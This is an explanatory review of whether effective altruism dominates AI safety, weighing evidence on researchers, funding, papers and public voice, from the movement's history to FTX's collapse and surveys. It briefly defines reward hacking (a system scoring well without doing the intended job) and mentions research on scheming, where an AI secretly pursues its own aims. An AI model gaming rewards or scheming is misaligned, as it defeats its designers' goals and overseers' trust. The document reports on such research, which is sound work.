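# Does effective altruism dominate AI safety research? The evidence on people, papers, money and public voice

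## What the claim means and what would count as evidence

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Critics and some people inside the field describe it as largely a project of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. In September 2026, Trump administration officials turned that description into a political attack. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports on a memo in which a political adviser to Trump wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline".

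In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) describe an older academic version of the complaint, in which scholars argued that the field's ties to EA and similar movements made its thinking uniform and excluded people outside those movements. Both versions combine several claims. Effective altruists might make up most of the field, write most of its papers, fund most of its work or do most of its talking in public, and any one of these could be true while the others are false.

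### The fields and the movements

AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early technical agenda, listed five problems. One was "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing the job its designers wanted. Another was how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The paper's first-named author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic.

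AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of labour. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say roughly that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the society that produced the data and uses the system. If a hiring program rejected qualified women, an ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions it learned from and who is responsible for the result. The two fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has had its own two conferences since 2018, whereas AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

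Effective altruism is a broad movement about which causes to prioritize. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Its adherents have since backed malaria nets, farm-animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

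Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because so many future lives would be lost. The rationalist community is an online and Bay Area community around the website LessWrong, with a strong interest in probability and errors of reasoning. It shares members with EA but is slightly older. *EA Safety* (Rao 2026) dates the community's beginnings to around 2006–07, on a blog called Overcoming Bias.

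Any of these can come without the others. A person who gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets is a model effective altruist, even with no opinion about AI or the distant future. A longtermist may think engineered pandemics are a bigger danger than AI, and people can enjoy LessWrong without donating anything. People can also be alarmed about AI without being effective altruists. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants AI stopped and criticizes the movement for being too close to the companies building it.

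People also work on AI safety for ordinary reasons. Bo and colleagues trace the field partly to safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen in complex technology. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a lot of safety work on immediate, practical problems with current systems. Some of it concerns adversarial robustness, which means making a system hold up when someone deliberately feeds it misleading input. A company that wants a reliable product has reason to pay for that work, and so does a bank worried about fraud. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Olvera, a member of the movement, reports that most of their acquaintances in AI safety work on things like computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and that many newcomers join because of AI rather than EA. This account draws on one insider's acquaintances,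 so it shows that such people exist but is weak evidence of how many there are.

People can fear extinction without being longtermists. David Krueger, who has long been one of the researchers in the field worried about extinction, objects in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* to the old label "long-term safety" because it implied that the danger was far off. Krueger thinks the relevant AI may arrive within a few years. If so, people alive now are at risk, and they may want to prevent extinction simply to live out their own lives. A survey question about whether AI might kill everyone therefore doesn't measure how many researchers are longtermists.

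### Where AI safety ends

Measuring the field requires deciding which work belongs to it. The most natural rule is to include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Safety Conception. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but argue that people in the field often act as though it were false.

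Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on a philosophical distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they sort actual cases. Under the Safety Conception, research on algorithmic bias, privacy breaches or misinformation plainly belongs to AI safety. In practice, they observe, people often treat such work as marginal or as something else altogether.

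They trace this to two conceptions of AI safety. Under what they call the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They cite a 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers whose foremost stated reason for existing is that misaligned AI may be civilisation's greatest risk ever. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and uses its methods to identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and manage them. This conception excludes different people, including philosophers who ask whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power and policy researchers who propose licences for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

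Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the wide rule on explanatory and practical grounds. They first argue that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and little in the methods ties it to catastrophe in particular. For example, a language model's hate speech and its instructions for making bombs both trace back to the text it was trained on. Their practical argument is that a narrow rule excludes projects and experts before anyone has compared how much harm they could prevent. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the team that presented its results as preparation for future systems would count as doing AI safety. This kind of gatekeeping favours researchers who already accept the catastrophic framing.

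One worry is that a wider field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

This is an argument about how people ought to use the term. As evidence of how people do use it, Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer definitions and mission statements that they selected, which show that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is. The wide definition is also hard to apply when counting, because it depends on a project's aim, which an abstract may not reveal. Still, the argument shows how the choice of definition can affect the result. Anyone who defines AI safety as work against existential catastrophe selects for a concern that is unusually common in EA, and will find more effective altruists for that reason alone.

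The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed over time. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by grouping their concern with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The term became broad enough that some of them later began saying "existential safety" when they meant the narrower concern. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the British government's AI safety institute, accepted the title of AI safety researcher but not that of "existential safety" researcher. Governments have also used the broad sense. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety.

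EA's share of AI safety research depends on which papers count as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and found that 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,500 of the safety-only papers had some tie to EA and that none of the other papers did. EA-tied work would make up 52% of the field if AI safety means the safety-only papers, but 23% if it means all 6,442. Two people using these different definitions would reach opposite conclusions about whether EA dominates AI safety from the same papers.

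### Four senses of "dominate" and three ties

"Dominate" can mean having more than half of the people, papers, money or public voice. Each measure also depends on what makes a person or paper "EA", for which there are three separate tests. A person is tied to EA by identity if they call themselves an effective altruist. Work is tied by funding if an EA-linked grant-maker pays for it, meaning one that the movement's members founded or staff, or that openly follows its ideas, whatever name it uses today. A person is tied by belief if they share the movement's views on AI risk.

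A hypothetical researcher studies why medical software gives dangerous advice when a patient's records are incomplete. The researcher's salary comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as linked to EA. The researcher worries about accidents, thinks longtermism is a mistake and has never identified with EA.

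This person has a tie by funding and neither of the other two. They would count as part of EA in a tally of grants but not in a survey of identity. A count of papers by funding would credit EA with all their papers, including the contributions of co-authors who had never heard of Coefficient Giving. If they warned a newspaper about medical accidents, the reporter could accurately call them an EA-funded expert, even though nothing in the warning came from the movement.

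Someone who rejects longtermism may still identify as an effective altruist, since many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty. Identity therefore has to be asked about separately.

The identity and funding tests can also point to different answers in real cases, as with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of the EA label in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," as Curi and Caputo note, and Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. Yet Scribner cites Time's reporting of deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Identity is probably also the test most exposed to politics. When a label becomes a liability, people drop it, sometimes without changing their minds, so a low count of people who identify as EA in late 2026 would be weaker evidence than the same count from a politically quieter year.

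Rao points out that EA has no formal membership, and would look at whether a recognisable set of ideas and methods has formed a person's approach to action, regardless of whether they identify with EA. Rao calls the result the "EA formation" and includes rationalism, longtermism, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry in it. This is the broadest version of the claim, and it covers people a survey question would miss, because people can absorb a movement's habits of thought without joining. It is also very hard to test, because a computer scientist who came to fear advanced AI by building it may sound much like one who learned the fear at an EA student group, and only their histories would distinguish them.

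Another weakness of the belief test is that the movement has no single belief about AI. Olvera describes those who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% as a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that wing's best-known book. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count among the oversimplified narratives about the field the idea that safety practitioners are all committed to strong longtermism. Shared belief is therefore weak evidence unless something else connects the person to EA.

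The table sets out what would count for and against the claim in each sense.

| Sense | Finding that would support the claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than half of a sample drawn from the whole field call themselves effective altruists | They are a minority, or a majority only in samples gathered through EA's own networks |
| Papers | More than half of safety papers have authors who identify with EA or hold grants from EA-linked funders | Most papers come from university and company teams with neither tie |
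| Money | EA-linked funders supply more than half of all spending, including the budgets of companies and governments | They lead among philanthropies but supply a minority of the total |
| Public voice | Most of the prominent signatories, lobbyists and experts in the press have a tie by identity or funding | Most of the prominent warnings come from people with neither tie |

People most easily misunderstand each other on the money row. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety", since global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson may well be right, but he is describing how EA divides its own spending. A large movement could give a small share of its budget to AI and still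 provide most of the money in a small field. Readers can make the same mistake about people if they take a survey's figure for the share of effective altruists who work on AI as the share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists.

Roytburg and Miller write that EA heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. That could be true even if effective altruists were a small minority in every row of the table, because a few early funders and organisers can decide which problems a field takes up and whom it trains. Establishing influence therefore requires different evidence, about who was there at the start and what they did.

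## Histories and fieldwork on how the field formed

The fear behind AI safety is much older than effective altruism. In 1960, as Wang recounts, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring us closer to a catastrophe in which they dominate people. Organisations to work on the problem were founded about forty years later. The people who built the field came from two quite different groups. One was a circle of philosophers, futurists and online writers, and the other was computer scientists who wanted their systems to stop failing. EA developed alongside the first group, and its largest funder took up AI safety only in 2015.

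### Two lines of descent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes it as a transhumanist organisation, which hoped technology would take people beyond their biological limits. Its purpose was to prepare for a "singularity", when machines would overtake human intelligence. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI that has the harmless goal of making paperclips but uses up everything people need to live, because its goal sets no limit.

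Yudkowsky's writing, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, drew in readers who later became researchers. Many of the field's most prominent people say his writing led them to join, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

MIRI and the paperclip argument both existed before EA began in 2009, so the movement did not invent the philosophical case for AI safety. But Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to these circles and now criticizes them, recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. EA also added a way to recruit people into the field. By 2022 its career advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance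 as its top two careers.

Computer scientists came to safety through a different line of research. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a neural network. By 2017 other researchers were working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network will stay within set limits. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses this research alongside much older engineering practice, such as civil aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly presents AI safety as basic engineering that the discipline should always have included.

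The best-known meeting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda whose first author was Dario Amodei. It covered reward hacking, human supervision, side effects, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions. For a delivery robot, the last three problems are how to avoid smashing a vase that stands on the shortest path, how to learn the job without trying every dangerous action, and how to cope with a building unlike those it trained in.

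An engineer could work on all of these problems without having heard of Bostrom. Yet Roytburg and Miller describe *Concrete Problems* as turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. Navaie traces a similar sequence, from Bostrom through a 2015 paper by Russell and two colleagues to *Concrete Problems*. Both histories follow ideas from text to text, which is good evidence of where the ideas first appeared in print but much weaker evidence of why any particular researcher took them up.

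### Who paid

Funding came after respectable scientists had begun to voice concern about AI risks. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on long-term AI risks, and in 2016 Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. During the same period, the largest EA-linked funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was deciding whether to fund this work. Taillandier and colleagues reconstruct that decision from the writings of its head, Holden Karnofsky.

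Karnofsky had considered MIRI in 2011 and declined to recommend a grant. Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but objected that few people with relevant knowledge endorsed MIRI's mission or its ability to carry it out. Karnofsky knew little about AI research and so gave the lack of endorsements a lot of weight.

By 2015 Karnofsky had changed position. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had suggested that the silence arose because no academic field had studied the question properly, so there were no established experts to defer to. On this view, Bostrom and the staff of MIRI had thought about it as carefully as anyone. Open Philanthropy talked informally with researchers and investors who had warned about AI, then made AI safety a priority. It later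 gave about $14 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and also funded Russell's centre at Berkeley.

An EA-linked funder eventually funded both traditions, though it started neither, and a public letter from outside the movement helped persuade it to do so. But the shift from "the experts are unconvinced" to "there are no experts yet" gave a philanthropist with no background in the subject unusual freedom to decide whose work counted as expertise.

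Taillandier and colleagues think this pattern is typical of the movement. Their paper combines three qualitative studies of areas that EA has funded: neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. The AI study draws on documents, archives and 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and the English university cities. It also uses 15 later interviews. In each area, they found that effective altruists claimed they could rank problems from the outside, often while admitting that they lacked formal training.

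EA organisations tried to change the science much more in AI safety than in tropical diseases. They saw the main task in AI safety as producing academic expertise that did not yet exist. For tropical diseases, they mostly funded treatments that already worked and rarely dealt with the scientists.

Two of the interviews show how this affected individuals. A graduate student had rejected EA's arguments about AI because they clashed with what the student knew of machine learning, but accepted them after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much possible future people matter. This student had quite a strong tie to EA through belief. A computer science professor thought that a better person might work on AI safety, but expected that doing so would mean losing funding and the means to support students. The professor's case suggests that an outside funder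 could have great influence simply because ordinary academic money was not available.

A researcher at Open Philanthropy told the interviewers that EA's leaders had moved towards a focus on existential risk faster than the rest of the community. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) studies a gap between EA's public image and its core. In the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed's summary of Gleiberman's research, causes such as animal welfare make up a reassuring public version of EA, while AI risk is closer to the core.

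All of this evidence comes from people whom the researchers chose because they belonged to EA or neighbouring communities. One interviewee guessed that 20 to 40 per cent of the people working on cultured meat were effective altruists. The paper gives no such estimate for AI safety.

### An epistemic community

Ahmed's work with four colleagues, begun at Princeton, is the most cited outside account of the field's culture. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the people around AI safety sustain themselves as a group through social, intellectual and organisational practices. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Two people can belong to such a community without meeting, provided they worry about the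 same outcomes and accept the same sorts of argument as evidence.

Ahmed explained on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours. Ahmed has interviewed people in the field, and for a companion project, alignment researchers were asked what they do from day to day. The published analysis covers four "sites" where the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

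Career advice and web forums together make up one of the sites the paper studies. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, all in order to do the most good. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed AI jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later added jobs at Microsoft and the British government. 80,000 Hours chooses causes by how important they are, how tractable they are and how few people already work on them. Ahmed objects that the last criterion no longer fits AI safety because the field now receives so much money.

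AI forecasting is another site. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive affect what people feel they must do now. Someone who expects it in three to five years has a reason to quit a doctorate. Ahmed wonders what people with such short timelines will say if it hasn't arrived by then.

AI safety researchers often post results on forums without peer review, and others build on them within days. This speeds up the exchange of ideas, but it also means the first readers usually share the author's assumptions.

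Prize competitions can reach a wider group, because people with no previous interest in the field can enter for the money. In 2022, an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards sponsored by the FTX Future Fund.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that ideas from EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety. They add that the community's members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so it will keep its voice in AI debates whatever critics say. There is good evidence of this community's existence and of how it brings people in.

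The paper can't show what share of AI safety the community makes up. The team began with the recipients of an EA fund, so they were certain to find EA money. To describe this community in detail, they also chose not to examine parallel ones, including AI ethics, in depth. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the paper characterises safety practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", which by definition excludes a specialist in the reliability of medical software.

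Ahmed thought most interviewees were earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Ahmed told the host of *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of it as a grant like any other. Funding may have been those professors' only tie to effective altruism.

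The study came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of critical papers in First Monday. Its editors told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published, and that earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too quick to generalise about people, criticisms the editors reject. They said the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Friendly reviewers are less likely to press an author on who is missing from the sample.

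Later writers have applied the study's findings too broadly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, cites it for a description of "the AI safety movement" that covers nearly all researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance, although the study examined only one community's institutions.

### Gebru's charge and the TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made the best-known charge of EA dominance. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, a 2022 essay in Wired, Gebru argued that EA was driving the research agenda of artificial intelligence as a whole, because "research priorities follow the funding." In Gebru's account, the movement believes that preventing an AI apocalypse is the world's most pressing problem, so its wealthy supporters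 fund companies, institutes and university groups that promise safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Gebru argued that these organisations build ever larger models, rivals join the race, and the products harm marginalised people now.

Gebru's essay is strongest on recruitment and money, citing the NeurIPS prizes, grants for campus organisers, and AI safety courses that EA chapters taught at universities such as Stanford. It is weaker on who counts as EA. Its most notable example is OpenAI, whose founding backers included Musk and Peter Thiel. The essay links them to EA because each spoke at an EA conference, which is weak evidence, and because Musk called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. Most of the harms it describes also come from companies racing to release products. Even if EA set off that race, it wouldn't follow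 that effective altruists do most AI safety research.

Members of the movement reacted very differently when the essay appeared on their forum. One proposed a database of misinformation about EA in major news outlets. Another advised against spending time on what they saw as a bad-faith attack. A third objected that Gebru had assumed that because the same investors paid for AI products and for safety research, their financial interests must have captured the research. But this reader still thought the best reply would be to work on the harms Gebru listed. Another forum writer went further in *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, calling such critics natural allies.

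The third reader is right that a shared investor does not prove a shared purpose. But a funder can influence researchers without controlling them. If it supports only some questions, even sincere researchers will drift towards those questions, and the professor who feared losing grants shows how strong that pressure can be.

Gebru and Torres later widened the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which appeared in the same special issue as Ahmed's study. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early, more libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines to transform the world abruptly, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Torres coined the word because leading figures such as Bostrom had links to so many of these movements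 that it was impractical to list them each time.

Gebru and Torres claim that the drive to build AGI grew out of the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test, and to give up on building a machine that does everything. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that both the field and the leading AI companies came directly out of them. On this account, the profit motive explains why Google or Microsoft invests in AGI but not why anyone set out to build it.

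Part of the genealogy is well supported. Taillandier and colleagues, who make no argument about eugenics, also found transhumanism at MIRI's origin, and a researcher at Bostrom's institute described EA to them as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The argument about present-day researchers is harder to support. Critics see it as guilt by association, since an idea's origins don't show what a person believes today. Globaia, which presents the paper's argument for general readers, also cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

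The thesis also fits poorly with the claim that EA in particular dominates. Effective altruism is one of seven items in the bundle and among the newest. If Gebru and Torres are right, the field's founding ideas came mainly from transhumanists who were active before anyone called themselves an effective altruist.

### Insularity

From late 2025, the argument shifted to how people in the field work. Transformer's article, published soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own people with little help from universities. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism came from inside the network.

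Many alignment researchers post first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Working in alignment isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum, because a researcher must also win the trust of existing members. In 2023 David Krueger collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding ordinary machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy.

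The personal ties are also close. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Christiano later led safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

One drawback is that fashions can spread without much outside resistance. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an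 AI secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, whose researchers had badly wanted to find language. The group worried that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon would over-interpret what they saw.

Academics also helped to keep AI safety research separate from academia. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Federal agencies had little interest in funding the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI. The separation was never complete, though. Workshops on AI safety were already a regular part of the big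 machine learning conferences when *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described the field as nascent.

Transformer concludes that EA "dominates the AI safety ecosystem", partly because EA made the subject a priority so early. The article's evidence concerns donors, training programmes and non-profits. It also reports that safety work increasingly takes place inside AI companies, which pay for it themselves, so the conclusion is much better supported for the non-profit part of the field than for the whole.

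Insularity also doesn't mean that people in the field agree. In *aog's Shortform*, an insider describes two influential camps within AI risk. One, around MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants AI development to slow or stop. The other, around Anthropic, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, concentrates on practical safety techniques for the kind of systems companies are building now. Both camps come from the same social world but want different things from governments and companies.

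In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent, and one person classified all the papers. The pilot also had no comparison group, and Navaie describes limited independent verification as common in mainstream AI research too. The lack of outside checks is a weakness, but the pilot provides no evidence that EA is to blame.

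### Anthropic and the three ties

Anthropic is the hardest case, because it employs many safety researchers and its leaders say they are not effective altruists. But in October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and two others to discuss MIRI's strategy, and MIRI's published notes described its visitors as members of the effective altruism community. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025. Manifund, a charitable funding site, lists Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety researchers, as a former research fellow at MIRI.

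These facts make it implausible that Anthropic's leaders know the movement only from a distance, but they don't establish whether those leaders identify as effective altruists. MIRI chose the label in the 2013 notes, and spouses don't necessarily share opinions. Both Amodeis have publicly declined the label, so they don't meet this test, whatever their reasons. Employees would need to be asked separately.

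Anthropic's funding tied it closely to effective altruism at the start. Gebru reported in 2022 that most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised came from Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who backs work on existential risk. The tie has weakened since, because commercial investors now supply most of the capital. Torres, a critic of the AI companies, says that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in the leading ones and expect a profit. A count of EA-funded papers could fairly include some of Anthropic's earliest research, but including a paper from 2026 would be hard to justify.

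Anthropic and EA overlap most in their beliefs. Anthropic's founders took the danger of advanced AI seriously enough to organise a company around it, and much of EA shares that concern. But many of the more pessimistic effective altruists think the company should not be building such systems at all. Anthropic also has old personal and financial ties to EA, though its leaders reject the name. Counting the whole company as "EA" or "not EA" therefore assumes an answer without examining the people in it.

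### The collapse of FTX as a test

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. He had been one of EA's largest funders and its most famous living example of getting rich in order to give. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and the fund dissolved. Comparing the field before and after the collapse gives a rough test of whether it depended on FTX's money or EA's good name, because if it did, it should have shrunk.

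EA's reputation suffered. By 2025, Taillandier and colleagues were describing the movement as "widely disparaged", with Bankman-Fried as its disgraced entrepreneur. It is less clear how many people stopped identifying with EA because of the scandal. As early as 2019, Ahmed was meeting people who wore EA merchandise but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community.

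In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues wondered whether the whole community might be gone within a year. By 2024, Ahmed thought it was bigger than ever, and headcounts of the field also rose between 2022 and 2025. Funding recovered, and its sources changed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compiled data on the field's funding and research, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies entered what had been a one-donor field, and that 2024 was a record year for new organisations.

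So AI safety did not need FTX, and it could grow while EA was in disgrace. That counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the field is simply EA under another name. It does not show that the field had stopped relying on EA-linked donors, because the biggest of them, Coefficient Giving, continued to make large grants. Donors close to EA also helped pay for MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors and whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Many people who joined the field after the scandal will have received training that these donors helped pay for, whatever they thought of EA.

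The timing also makes it hard to isolate the FTX scandal's effect on AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same day that Wired published Gebru's essay and less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Ahmed saw sceptics at the edges of the safety community suddenly become concerned once they had used ChatGPT, and governments that had shown little interest began to set up institutes. The scandal may have driven away very few people and donors, or it may have driven away many whom ChatGPT then more than replaced, and the growth of AI safety would look the same in either case. EA's work on malaria and farm animals would be a better test, because it went through the same scandal without anything like ChatGPT to bring in new supporters.

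## Surveys and headcounts of people who work on AI safety

AI safety kept growing after the FTX scandal, but no survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of people in the field whether they call themselves effective altruists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) grouped 111 AI experts as safety researchers, academics or industry professionals and examined where they disagreed. A February 2026 survey asked attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, about extinction risk, the arrival of AGI and how to divide resources. Neither survey was designed to measure how many respondents belonged to EA.

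Any estimate of the share therefore has to rely on surveys designed for other purposes. Most of them recruited respondents through EA's own websites, programmes or contacts, which limits what they can show about people those channels didn't reach.

### AE Studio's paired surveys

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. It published the findings in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio found nearly all the participants by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, and gave $40 to a charity or research organisation for each eligible reply. Researchers were eligible if they had a current grant for alignment work, and effective altruists if they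 spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

AE Studio meant the second survey for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Effective altruists who did such work were supposed to fill in the first survey, so the second cannot be used to count them. The write-up also does not report how many of the 125 researchers identify with EA.

A reader asked how AE Studio had handled the overlap between the two groups. AE Studio agreed that some overlap was unavoidable, but said the groups had given very different answers when both surveys asked how involved they were in alignment. It took this as strong evidence that the samples were completely different. The answers are good evidence that the two groups do different work, but much weaker evidence that they have different loyalties, because an alignment researcher who had given a tenth of their income to charity for ten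 years would have answered the question like any other alignment researcher.

Another reader, who had quit the survey partway through, suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. About 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, although an employer was listed even if only one respondent worked there.

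The two groups did differ in other ways. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers, but only by about two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive, against 55% of the researchers. On a questionnaire about moral values, the effective altruists scored higher for compassion and the researchers for liberty. Alignment researchers are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of effective altruists. But they could still be drawn from the movement's young male engineers, so these differences don't show how many of the researchers are effective altruists.

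The effective altruists supported longtermism less than they had expected. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about a quarter thought its shift towards them had been a good thing. They had predicted that more than 40% of the community would agree with each statement. They also overestimated how promising the community would consider AI as a cause, predicting an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 when the actual average was 3.84. They rated global health, animal welfare and research on how to choose causes more highly than AI. More of them gave their $40 to a fund for GiveWell's top charities (33 people) than to the Long-Term Future Fund (17 people).

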